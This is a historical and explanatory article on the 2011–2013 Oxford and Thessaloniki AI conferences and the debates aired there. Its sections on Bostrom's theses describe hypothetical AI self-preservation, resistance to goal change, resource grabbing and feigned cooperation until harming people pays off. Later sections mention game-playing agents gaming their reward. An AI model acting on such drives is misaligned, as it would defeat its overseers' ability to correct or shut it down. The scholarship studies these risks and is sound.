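# AGI-Impacts 2012, the Philosophy and Theory of AI conferences, and the 2014 journal issue on the risks of artificial general intelligence

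## What were these conferences, and who organised them?

AGI-Impacts 2012 was a conference on the risks and effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), held at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December 2012. AGI means a machine that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can, rather than one specialised task such as playing chess. Nobody had built such a machine in 2012. The speakers asked how one would affect people if it were built, and how its builders might make it safe.

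The conference was one of five with overlapping organisers, held between January 2011 and September 2013. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Vincent Müller did much of the work. FHI was a research institute at Oxford University led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Müller was a philosopher with posts in Thessaloniki and Oxford. Four of the five conferences met in Oxford, including the second in Müller's series "Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence" (PT-AI). The first PT-AI conference met in Thessaloniki, Greece.

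| Date | Event or publication | Place | Subject or origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–17 January 2011 | Winter Intelligence Conference | Oxford | Consciousness, kinds of intelligence, the future of AI |
| 3–4 October 2011 | PT-AI, first conference | Thessaloniki | Philosophy and theory of AI |
| 8–11 December 2012 | AGI-12 | Oxford | Research aimed at building AGI |
| 10–11 December 2012 | AGI-Impacts | Oxford | Risks and effects of AGI |
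| 21–22 September 2013 | PT-AI, second conference | Oxford | Philosophy and theory of AI |
| June 2014 | Special issue, *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, volume 26, number 3 | – | Nine papers from AGI-Impacts |
| 2016 | *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence* (Springer) | – | Papers from the second PT-AI conference |
| 2016 | *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (CRC Press) | – | The special issue as a book, with new chapters |

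The December dates overlap because the organisers treated AGI-Impacts as the second part of AGI-12, according to *Artificial General Intelligence*, the Oxford Martin School's public notice of the event. AGI-12 was the fifth annual conference of the researchers trying to build AGI. In *AGI@Oxford*, its chair, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2012), offered AGI-12 attendees free admission to AGI-Impacts and listed a local organising committee of six Oxford researchers, including Bostrom and Müller. *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)*, a notice on the philosophy listings site PhilEvents, lists four of those six (Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom, Müller and Anders Sandberg) as the organisers of AGI-Impacts.

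The book *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2016) collects 33 papers, most from the PT-AI conference in Oxford. A second book, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2016), reissues the papers from AGI-Impacts and adds two chapters, one by Daniel Dewey of FHI on how to reduce the danger from a very fast rise in machine intelligence, and one by Mark Bishop, who saw no good reason to fear for human survival.

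### The philosophers and the builders

Philosophers had argued about artificial intelligence for decades before 2011, mostly about whether it was possible. PT-AI's announcement of the Thessaloniki conference reduced the classical debates to two questions: "Can machines think?" and "Can a machine do x?", where x is a particular human ability. The best-known critics answered no to at least one of them. Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, held that human skill depends on bodily know-how and a feel for the situation, which nobody can write down as rules. John Searle held that a program manipulates symbols without understanding what they mean, however good its answers seem.

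Müller thought this debate needed fresh material. AI systems had improved greatly and spread into everyday life, while many researchers had come to doubt the "classical" approach of programming explicit symbols and rules. They were turning to neural networks, statistical methods and robots that learn through their bodies, among other approaches. The announcement therefore called for people from various backgrounds to re-examine the old problems, with AI researchers in a central role.

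The AGI community, which had held an annual conference since 2008, complained instead that AI had lost sight of its purpose. The field's founders in the 1950s had wanted to build thinking machines. That proved very hard, and over the following decades most researchers moved to "narrow AI", meaning systems that show intelligence on specific, tightly limited tasks. The AGI Conference's *Announcement* (2011) called for a return to the original goal and described the series as the only major one devoted wholly to building machines with general intelligence at the human level and beyond. The 2011 meeting drew over 200 registrations, more than any earlier meeting, but still a small number for an engineering field. Müller (2014), in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, his editorial to the special issue, observed that nearly all actual work in AI remained specialised.

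Confidence set the AGI researchers apart as much as ambition did. According to Müller's summary, they believed that existing approaches were in principle sufficient to reach human-level intelligence in the foreseeable future. Many philosophers still regarded it as an open question whether a machine could have general intelligence at all, but the AGI researchers considered that question largely settled and saw the remaining problem as how to build such a machine.

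Neither group had traditionally focused on danger. A philosopher could study whether machines think without asking whether a thinking machine might harm anyone, and an engineer could work towards AGI on the assumption that it would be useful. The question of risk is what would happen if such a machine existed. Müller pointed out that one can take this question seriously without believing that the AGI researchers were on the right track, though it becomes more urgent if they had a real chance of success in the coming decades. The two groups could therefore discuss risk even where they disagreed about feasibility.

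### The organisers and their money

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, at first for three years, with funding from James Martin, the donor behind what became the Oxford Martin School. In its early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and it worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, such as ways of improving memory and attention. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes how its work shifted towards AI. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became a separate book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. FHI hired Armstrong and Dewey in 2011 and 2012 to work on the technical side of AI safety. Sandberg worked at the institute and wrote the history in the year it closed. He warned that it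 would be neither unbiased nor complete, but its outline fits the conference programmes.

A second grant from the Martin School did the most to make the conferences possible. It paid for the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which began in 2011 and brought FHI £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. The programme's researchers were to look thirty to fifty years ahead. Their subjects ranged from machine superintelligence to synthetic biology and surveillance, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*. The programme sponsored the Thessaloniki conference (the only one held outside Oxford), helped to organise AGI-Impacts, and co-hosted the second PT-AI conference, as the Future of Humanity Institute (2013) announced.

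The same programme brought Müller to Oxford. According to his CV, he was a professor at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki from 1998 to 2019 and a James Martin Research Fellow at Oxford from 2011 to 2015, which explains how one series could meet in both cities. He also coordinated EUCog, a European network of researchers on cognitive systems and robotics, which sponsored both the Thessaloniki conference and AGI-Impacts. Sandberg credited him with "much of the success with the AI conferences".

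Müller also edited most of the printed record of the meetings: the 2014 special issue, both 2016 books, and the May 2012 issue of the journal *Minds and Machines*, which contains the invited papers from Thessaloniki. One of those papers is Bostrom's argument that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Müller's introductions are the fullest statements of the meetings' aims, but they give an organiser's view, and a participant from the AGI side might have described the aims differently.

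The Singularity Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the risks of AI, played a smaller part. It sent a speaker to Oxford in January 2011 and put up a $1,000 prize for the best paper on AGI safety at the December 2012 conferences. On 30 January 2013 it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but its mission remained "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society".

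Müller thought the word "singularity" had lost its standing among academics, and he cited the institute's new name in support. The word here means a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The institute explained that it had sold its annual Singularity Summit to a separate organisation, Singularity University, and had agreed to give up the name to prevent confusion between the two. MIRI (2013) added that researchers had told it they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan". Müller was thus partly right, because although a commercial agreement forced the change, academic embarrassment influenced the choice of a new name.

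### Some terms of the debate

A *superintelligence*, in Bostrom's usage, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain of interest. A chess program that beats every human player does not qualify, because it is superior at only one thing. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) defined a separate idea, human-level machine intelligence, as a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Many writers on risk expected human-level machine intelligence to lead to superintelligence. If people can design a machine as clever as its designers, that machine can help to design a better one, which can design a better one still. This runaway process is called an *intelligence explosion*.

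To reason about what a machine of this kind would do, several of the contributors borrowed a tool from economics and decision theory. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, and the agent acts so as to make that number as high as it can. Since outcomes are usually uncertain, the agent weighs them by their probability:

expected utility of an action = sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action) × (utility of the outcome)

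Suppose a chess program scores a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. One move gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing, so the expected utility is 0.6. Another gives a 40% chance of winning, 50% of a draw and 10% of losing, so the expected utility is 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. The program picks the second move. Anything the utility function leaves out, such as the opponent's enjoyment or the electricity bill, does not affect the choice. In this literature, a machine's "goals" often means no more than this, and the term need not imply that the machine wants or feels anything.

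The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who sat on the organising committee of AGI-12, devised *AIXI*, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. Because it does not know what kind of world it is in, it considers every computer program that could be producing what it has observed so far. It gives more weight to shorter programs, with each extra bit of length halving the weight. It then chooses the action that leads to the most total reward on average across all those possible worlds. AIXI gives theorists a precise definition of a very intelligent agent, and they can prove things about it. Nobody can build it, because no algorithm can carry out the calculation exactly, however long it runs. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* understates the difficulty by saying that AIXI would need more computing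 power than all the matter in the universe could provide. Researchers work with simplified versions instead.

*Machine ethics* is the project of giving machines moral rules or moral reasoning of their own, so that they can tell permissible actions from impermissible ones. Most of what is now called AI ethics instead concerns how people ought to build and use machines.

### The Winter Intelligence Conference of January 2011

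The Future of Humanity Institute first brought many of these ideas together at a conference in Oxford from 14 to 17 January 2011. Sandberg called it the institute's first conference explicitly focused on AI, though that description fits the first two days less well. The institute's published programme opened with a symposium at St Catherine's College on *The Unity of Consciousness*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Tim Bayne about what holds a person's experiences together at any one time.

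On the second day, at Jesus College, the speakers discussed kinds of intelligence that the usual arguments about IQ leave out. The philosopher Bryce Huebner argued that groups can be intelligent if they have the right internal organisation and are more than a collection of individuals. The economist Garett Jones argued that a person's cognitive ability may benefit their society more than it benefits them. The philosopher Jesse Prinz spoke on emotions, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber spoke on universal AI and a formal theory of fun.

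The third day was about the future of machine intelligence, and its mix of speakers was the closest to what the organisers would try again in 2012. Matthew Blaschko of Oxford and Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan covered machine vision and the learning of basic knowledge. Moshe Looks of Google discussed how far simple statistical models might go with enormous amounts of data. Demis Hassabis, then at University College London and a founder of the new company DeepMind, proposed building AGI by combining neuroscience with machine learning. Randal Koene spoke on minds that could run on something other than a brain. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute gave the two talks on safety. Bostrom's was on the problem of controlling a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky's was titled "Friendly AI: Why It's Not That Simple".

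The last day was a workshop at the Ashmolean Museum on the intelligence explosion, based on the manuscript that became *Superintelligence*. Participants had to read about 125 pages beforehand. Four sessions covered, in order, the events leading up to an explosion, the powers of the resulting machine, the speed of the process, and the outcomes Bostrom expected by default. Müller later described AGI-Impacts as the first conference on the risks of AI. That is true of full conferences with an open call for papers, but a smaller group had spent a day on much the same subject almost two years earlier.

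In an informal poll on the third day, Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms, a response rate of roughly 41%, which implies an audience of about 85. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy; the rest came from business and other fields, including physics and literature. Most had thought about machine intelligence a good deal before they arrived. Sandberg and Bostrom found no statistically significant differences between fields in the answers about who would develop human-level AI, what form it would take and how well things would turn out. However, the sample included only six philosophers, all of whom had chosen to attend, so the poll could have missed quite a large disagreement between philosophers and engineers.

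## How did superintelligence enter a philosophy of AI conference in 2011?

The first PT-AI conference took place on 3 and 4 October 2011 at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki. Müller counted 52 speakers in his *Report for “The Reasoner”* (2011), but he probably meant talks, because PT-AI's *Program* (2011) lists 52 talks, several with more than one author. Three were hour-long keynotes, ten were invited talks of 45 minutes, and the other 39 were half-hour talks that reviewers chose from anonymous abstracts.

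Dreyfus gave the opening keynote, "Are we there yet? And is it what we expected?" Rolf Pfeifer, a roboticist from Zurich, spoke on embodiment, the view that intelligence depends on having a body and using it to act in the world. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, closed the conference with a talk on robots and ethics. Most of the other speakers discussed whether thinking is computation, whether it needs a body, and whether a machine could be conscious. Typical titles were "Limits of Computational Explanation of Cognition", "Are robots embodied?" and "How to make a robot that feels".

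### Four talks out of 52

Only four talks, under 8% of the programme, were about machines more intelligent than people or about making advanced AI safe. Bostrom spoke on the control problem, the problem of how the builders of a superintelligence could keep it from doing harm. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave two talks, one on the "singularity paradox" (the fear that a machine could be superintelligent and still lack common sense) and one against machine ethics as a route to safety. Armstrong spoke on "Oracle AI", a machine that only answers questions. Sandberg's talk could be counted as a fifth. He discussed whether whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain as software, is feasible. All five talks were in parallel sessions, so participants could easily miss them.

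Superintelligence seems to have arrived mainly through the Oxford connection. Bostrom, Armstrong and Sandberg all worked at FHI, whose sister programme had brought Müller to Oxford and helped to sponsor the conference. Bostrom also sat on the programme committee of 30. Armstrong and Sandberg still had to get their abstracts past the reviewers, as did Yampolskiy, who had no post at Oxford. There is little sign that the philosophers had been asking for the subject. PT-AI's *Call for Papers* invited work on any aspect of the philosophy and theory of AI and did not mention superintelligence. After the conference, the invited speakers met privately to discuss the field's agenda. The themes listed in PT-AI's *Workshops* were computation, representation, embodiment, ethics, consciousness and the frame problem (how a machine can tell which facts matter in a situation), followed by an "etc."

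### First steps and last steps

Dreyfus used his keynote to warn of the "first step fallacy", which is taking an early success as evidence that the remaining steps are feasible too. He credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had used it against the AI optimism of the 1960s. Dreyfus wrote afterwards that someone who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on. Mark Bishop, who also spoke in Thessaloniki, made the same point in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, writing that a monkey gets slightly nearer the moon by climbing a tree but can never reach it that way.

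Some people conclude that nobody should take the first steps in robot ethics because nobody knows whether engineers will ever build a fully responsible artificial agent. Moor replied, in effect, that this inference is a "last step fallacy". In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, he had also defended robot ethics as a legitimate field of research and asked whether not trying would be too great a risk.

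The two warnings are compatible. Early progress does not show that the goal is reachable, but early work can still be worthwhile when the goal is in doubt. So someone who agrees with Dreyfus that human-level AI is very uncertain can study what it would do. Müller observed something like this attitude at the conference, where he found growing urgency about the ethics of AI "whether or not AI is ultimately 'possible'".

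Müller also noticed that the participants were working on different problems. Some asked which mental properties intelligence requires and whether a machine could have them. Others asked how to get more intelligent behaviour out of machines without aiming at mental properties. Mental properties took up much of the discussion in Thessaloniki, but Müller grouped Bostrom with the people interested in behaviour. This helps explain how superintelligence could be on the programme. Bostrom could discuss it without settling the classical debate, because a machine that outplans everyone is a problem whether or not it understands anything in Searle's sense.

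Müller reported "a move towards respectability" for discussion of a singularity, and named Dreyfus, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yampolskiy as participants. A few months later, in *Introduction*, the opening piece of the journal issue from the conference, Müller (2012) called the idea of machines surpassing human intelligence "now acceptable". But Müller was the organiser, four talks are not many, and Dreyfus was there to attack the idea. The respectability amounted to a leading critic thinking the singularity worth arguing against at a philosophy conference.

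Müller attributed the change to continued technical success, which he said had made people readier to discuss human-level AI as a real possibility. That may well be why interest grew, but Dreyfus had warned about this kind of evidence. In the same introduction, Müller himself called it "a risky strategy" to ignore AI's basic problems on the grounds that the systems keep getting better.

### The journal issue and the book

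Müller let invited speakers publish in the journal *Minds and Machines* and speakers from the reviewed sections publish in a book from Springer. He had planned a double issue of the journal, but the May 2012 issue contains only five papers besides his introduction. They are by Bostrom, Dreyfus, Oron Shagrir (on which physical systems carry out a computation sufficient for cognition), Kevin O'Regan (on conscious feeling) and Antoni Gomila with two colleagues (on what makes a mind systematic). The other eight keynote and invited speakers have no paper in the issue.

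The book came out in September 2012, though it is dated 2013. It contains 30 papers, which reviewers judged first as long abstracts and then as full papers, according to Müller (2012) in *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence*. It includes both of Yampolskiy's papers, Armstrong's "Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI" and Sandberg's paper on brain emulation. All the talks on superintelligence and safety were therefore published, while nine other section talks were not, though some of those speakers may never have submitted a full paper. PT-AI later put the book's downloads at about 15,000 a year, a lot for conference proceedings in philosophy.

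### Any intelligence with almost any goal

Bostrom's talk had the same title, "Superintelligence: The Control Problem", as one he had given in Oxford in January, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. In his journal paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) addressed the prior question of why anyone should expect a superintelligence to need controlling, rather than to be wise enough to behave well. He answered with two theses that depend on the distinction between a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which it pursues as a means to something else.

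In the *orthogonality thesis*, Bostrom described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He meant that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, almost every point represents a possible agent.

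Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, that is, skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An agent can use that skill to search for the best plan for any goal, whether curing a disease or counting the grains of sand on a beach, and being good at the search does not determine which goal it has. The phrase "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

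Bostrom thought people resist this conclusion because every intelligent mind they have met is human. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, because evolution would have shaped it, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

A philosopher might object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is good, and that the discovery would move it to act. David Hume denied this, holding that a belief cannot motivate anyone without some desire. If Hume was right, the objection fails. But Bostrom did not want the thesis to depend on Hume, and he gave three ways in which it could survive if Hume was wrong:

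- The agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs motivate it to do.
- It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate by themselves.
- Its workings might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also distinguished intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense that some philosophers give the word. Derek Parfit had imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom took no position on whether it is. The man could still be excellent at planning, including scheduling all his pain for Tuesdays, and planning ability is what matters for predicting what a powerful system will do.

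The thesis does not imply that a superintelligence would probably have bad goals, or that it would be easy to give it good ones. Bostrom wrote that people might deliberately build one that values human welfare, but he noted that giving a machine a chosen goal might be hard even for someone who knew how to make it intelligent. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from the possibility of hostile AI to its likelihood, which is a fair complaint about some uses of the thesis. Bostrom did suggest something about likelihood when he wrote that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would probably be technically easier to build than one with humanlike values. But that is a separate claim about engineering, and the paper contains little argument for it.

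### Five instrumental goals

Bostrom thought a superintelligence's behavior could be predicted to some extent, even though its possible goals vary widely. Its designers might know which goal they had given it, or it might inherit human motives if they built it by copying a brain. For other cases, he relied on the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that attaining several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008 about AI "drives". Bostrom avoided the word because it suggests a felt urge, whereas people with all sorts of aims find it useful to file a tax return without having a drive to do so.

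Bostrom discussed five such goals and said where the reasons for them give out.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps with most final goals | When the reason is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can keep working towards its goal | Exact copies can carry on the work |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping its present final goals) | Its future self will work for those goals only if it still has them | Others reward the agent for changing its goals, or part of a goal costs too much to store |
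| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | The agent can get reliable expert advice, or the improvement costs more than it is worth |
| Technological perfection | Better methods produce more of what the agent values from the same inputs | Developing and learning the technology costs too much |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project | Rivals already hold the resources, or the agent lacks cheap means of getting them |

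One of Bostrom's footnotes explains why even an agent with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make 32 paperclips, and its utility function gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. It makes them, counts them, and is 99% sure that it has succeeded, so its expected utility is 0.99. A second check raises this to 0.999 and a third to 0.9999. The gains shrink, but if the utility function ignores the electricity and equipment used, another check is always slightly better than stopping. The machine then has a reason to acquire more resources for more checks.

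Together, the two theses imply that a machine with a pointless goal could be dangerous. A superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to gather unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. People might be threats, and their bodies contain matter it could use. The machine might cooperate with people until it expected to produce more digits by destroying them. This conclusion is strongest for an agent without serious rivals. Bostrom acknowledged that other powerful agents would complicate the reasoning in ways that nobody yet fully understood.

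### Would a superintelligence think better of its goals?

Ten years later, Müller, who had organised the conference, objected to the usual argument for catastrophic risk from AI in a paper with Cannon, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021). They set out the argument as two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They thought each premise was true "under the right interpretation", but that "intelligence" had to mean something different in each for both to be true.

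The premise about losing control concerns general intelligence, meaning everything that humans can do with their minds and more. Humans can reflect on their goals and sometimes give them up for ethical reasons, so a machine that exceeds them in every respect should be able to do this too. For example, someone raised to count grains of sand might come to see that this wasted their life. The orthogonality premise concerns only skill in reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon doubted that a machine with only this skill would escape human control. They asked how a program that plays chess better than any person, but has no information about anything beyond the board, would ever come to consider the rest of the world.

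The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agreed that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but asked what standard it would use. If a machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips considered switching to preserving ecosystems, it would still judge the switch by its current goal. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep that goal. Häggström found exceptions. For example, a stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine changed its goal, and promise to make a huge number of them if it did. Changing the goal would then result in more paperclips.

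Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, generalised the reply by distinguishing moral understanding from moral motivation. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and have no motivation to act on them. Some philosophers hold that this is impossible, because anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. Dung answered that on this view the machine would not count as making a sincere moral judgement, but it could still say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, so the view does not rule out the danger.

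These replies show that the ability to reflect does not guarantee a change of goals, but they assume a machine with a settled final goal by which it judges everything else. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximiser could not recognise a worthier goal and adopt it. Häggström answered that such a machine would never have been a paperclip maximiser. That is true by definition, but it leaves open how many real machines would have a fixed final goal. Häggström doubted whether humans have final goals at all.

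Dung offered some evidence from reinforcement learning, in which engineers train a system to increase a numerical reward. They can make a system very good at earning almost any reward they specify, even a silly one, and some game-playing programs have learned to circle endlessly collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. Dung left open whether training on any reward at all could also produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need. The doubt about chess programs applies to narrow skill. Häggström's machine also has instrumental intelligence, but it can use that intelligence across many environments, including ones where people might try to switch it off.

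### Dreyfus and Bostrom on progress

In the same issue, Dreyfus questioned whether there would ever be a superintelligence to worry about. He argued that AI researchers of the 1960s had condemned their work to failure by unknowingly turning rationalist philosophy into a research programme, looking for the features, rules and representations behind human thought. He saw no reason to think that the field was making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible, and he thought talk of incremental progress made no sense without some assurance that it was. He regarded the excitement about the singularity as close to religion, a wish among hard-headed materialists to turn themselves into information and live for ever, and suggested that people would do better to accept their mortal bodies.

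Bostrom's claims are about what various agents would do if someone built them, and they would be just as true if nobody ever did. He made no forecast in his paper, so he did not commit the first step fallacy, and Dreyfus's history of failed predictions does not refute either thesis. That history is relevant to how urgent the subject was, which depends on how likely anyone is to build such an agent. Dreyfus's warning against extrapolating from early success is still sound, but his further claim that there was no reason to think the field was getting anywhere has held up much less well.

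Bostrom and Dreyfus disagreed more deeply about intelligence itself. Bostrom treated it as a search for good plans, which a mind could carry out without a body and for any goal. This would have looked to Dreyfus much like the rationalist picture he had spent his career attacking. If he was right about bodily skill, and intelligence required a humanlike body and humanlike concerns, a superintelligence that cared only about paperclips would be harder to imagine, and the orthogonality thesis would be harder to defend. Neither man argued this point against the other in the journal issue.

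## What happened at Oxford in December 2012?

Fourteen months after the Thessaloniki conference, the Future of Humanity Institute held AGI-Impacts 2012, a conference devoted to the risks of AGI. The institute attached it to AGI-12 so that much of the audience would be people trying to build AGI. Both events met at St Anne's College under the joint name Winter Intelligence Multi-Conference.

### The call for papers

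The organisers asked seven questions in their call for papers, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Three were about what intelligent and superintelligent machines would do to the world, and how computer science, mathematics and philosophy could help forecast this. Two were about how to make advanced AI both safe and predictable, and whether research on control methods could lead to security protocols that engineers could implement. The organisers also asked how a field that cannot run experiments could stay rigorous, and which directions of research people should play down or avoid, which could have included AGI researchers' own work.

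Authors had until 31 August 2012 to submit an abstract of 400 to 800 words. The organisers promised to publish selected papers in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in 2013.

All the organisers named in the call worked at Oxford, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who handled the practical arrangements. Yet Müller wrote in his editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, that the AGI community had initiated the connection, and he thanked its members for their openness to questions of security. The history of the AGI conferences supports his point about openness, but not his claim about who made the first approach. Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, regularly attended these meetings. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a log of his own work, lists talks he gave at an AGI workshop on social and ethical implications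 in 2008 and at another on the future of AGI in 2011. AGI researchers had therefore discussed the subject before 2012, but only in workshops.

It is less clear who paid. Müller thanked EUCog, the European network he coordinated, and an organisation called Saving Homo Sapiens. The PhilEvents listing instead gives the sponsors as AGI and AISB, a British society for AI research. The sponsors may have changed after the listing went up, or the two societies may have been named as sponsors without giving money.

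### Two afternoons among the AGI sessions

The call described AGI-Impacts as "immediately following" AGI-12, but in practice the two overlapped. PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)* gives the timetable:

| Day | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 8 December | Keynotes by Margaret Boden, David Hanson and Angelo Cangelosi | Keynote by Bostrom; two sessions on cognitive architectures |
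| Sunday 9 December | Sessions on universal intelligence and on conceptual issues | Sessions on cognitive architectures and on mathematical tools |
| Monday 10 December | Two AGI-12 tutorials | AGI-Impacts, first session |
| Tuesday 11 December | AGI-12 session on neuroscience; discussion of a roadmap to AGI | AGI-Impacts, second session |

One of Monday's two tutorials taught participants to use CHREST, a cognitive architecture. A cognitive architecture is an overall design for a mind, specifying how parts such as memory, perception and learning fit together. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who had long worked in AI, gave the other tutorial, on how a planet can produce minds, mathematics and music. On Tuesday Ben Goertzel and the AI researcher Joscha Bach led an hour-long discussion on whether groups with different approaches to AGI could agree on a common plan for developing and testing it.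 After lunch, participants could hear about why AGI might be dangerous.

Müller estimated that about 150 people attended the main AGI meeting, AGI-12, and wrote that the "vast majority" also came to AGI-Impacts. He did not say how many people came only for AGI-Impacts. AGI-12 still had sessions on both mornings, and its registrants could attend AGI-Impacts in the afternoons at no extra charge. High attendance is therefore weaker evidence of interest in risk than it might seem, though attending was optional.

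He also did not say how many philosophers were there. Three weeks before the event, Sandberg (2012) had told prospective helpers in *Volunteers for AGI12?* to expect AI researchers, philosophers, and people from FHI and the Singularity Institute. Participants seem to have published very little about the discussions. Hibbard's log for that month has entries for a prize and for a video of a North Atlantic storm, which he filmed on the way home. It is hard to tell from these sources whether the builders and the people worried about risk argued with each other, or whether anyone changed their mind. There were thirteen talks in the two afternoons, which cannot have left much time for debate.

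### Safety on the AGI-12 programme

Bostrom spoke to the AGI researchers about safety before AGI-Impacts began, in a keynote on the first afternoon called "The Superintelligence Control Problem". He had an hour with nothing else on the timetable, whereas in Thessaloniki he had competed with parallel sessions. IEET's *The SuperIntelligence Control Problem* (2013), a short notice from a think tank that Bostrom co-founded, describes the subject as the catastrophic risks of a system that can improve itself, and what people can predict about such a system once it is free to act in the outside world.

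That morning David Hanson, the founder of Hanson Robotics, had given a keynote on "Growing Friendly AGI via GENI, Glue and Lovable Characters". Judging by the title, Hanson hoped that friendly machines could grow out of characters people would love. Bostrom had reason to be sceptical of such a plan, because on his account a machine could cooperate purely as a means to some other goal, and a lovable manner would then be poor evidence of that goal. It is not known whether the two men discussed this in Oxford.

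dblp's *AGI 2012*, the contents list of the proceedings in a computer science database, has 38 papers, and none is by a keynote speaker. Only two of the 38 are plainly about safety, and Hibbard wrote both. "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors" sets out a design for an agent that he argued would avoid the known kinds of risk, and "Decision Support for Safe AI Design" is a companion to it. He presented them on Sunday in the session on conceptual issues, alongside papers on measuring social intelligence and on errors in human judgement. Speakers in these sessions had fifteen minutes each, followed by a long panel discussion.

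A third paper is indirectly connected with safety. Daniel Dewey of FHI proved a theorem about how an agent makes decisions when it has a causal model, meaning a model of what causes what. Hibbard wrote a note relating this result to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which states that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions will choose as if it were maximising expected utility. Such results matter to people who study risk because these researchers use utility functions to work out what a machine would do.

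Most of the remaining papers were about building or defining intelligence. Six dealt with universal intelligence, the field of Hutter's AIXI, and Hutter co-wrote two of them. Olle Häggström, who defended the orthogonality thesis against Müller and Cannon nine years later, co-wrote a technical paper on neural networks. Paul Rosenbloom of the University of Southern California won the prize for best paper for work on his cognitive architecture, Sigma, according to USC ICT's *Paul Rosenbloom Wins Kurzweil Prize for Best Paper* (2012).

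### The Turing Prize

The Singularity Institute gave Hibbard its $1,000 prize for "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors". In his log, he dates the award to 11 December, the last day of the meeting. The prize was for work on how to develop safe architectures or goals for AGI. The institute named it after Alan Turing, who was born in 1912 and had written that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control".

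The winning paper on safety thus came from the builders' conference, although Hibbard, its author, told his university, "I'm not trying to create AI" (Hobson, 2012, *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*). He expected IBM, Google, the American defence research agency DARPA or another well-resourced organisation to do that. He compared his work to the study of climate change, since both deal with the unintended consequences of things people want.

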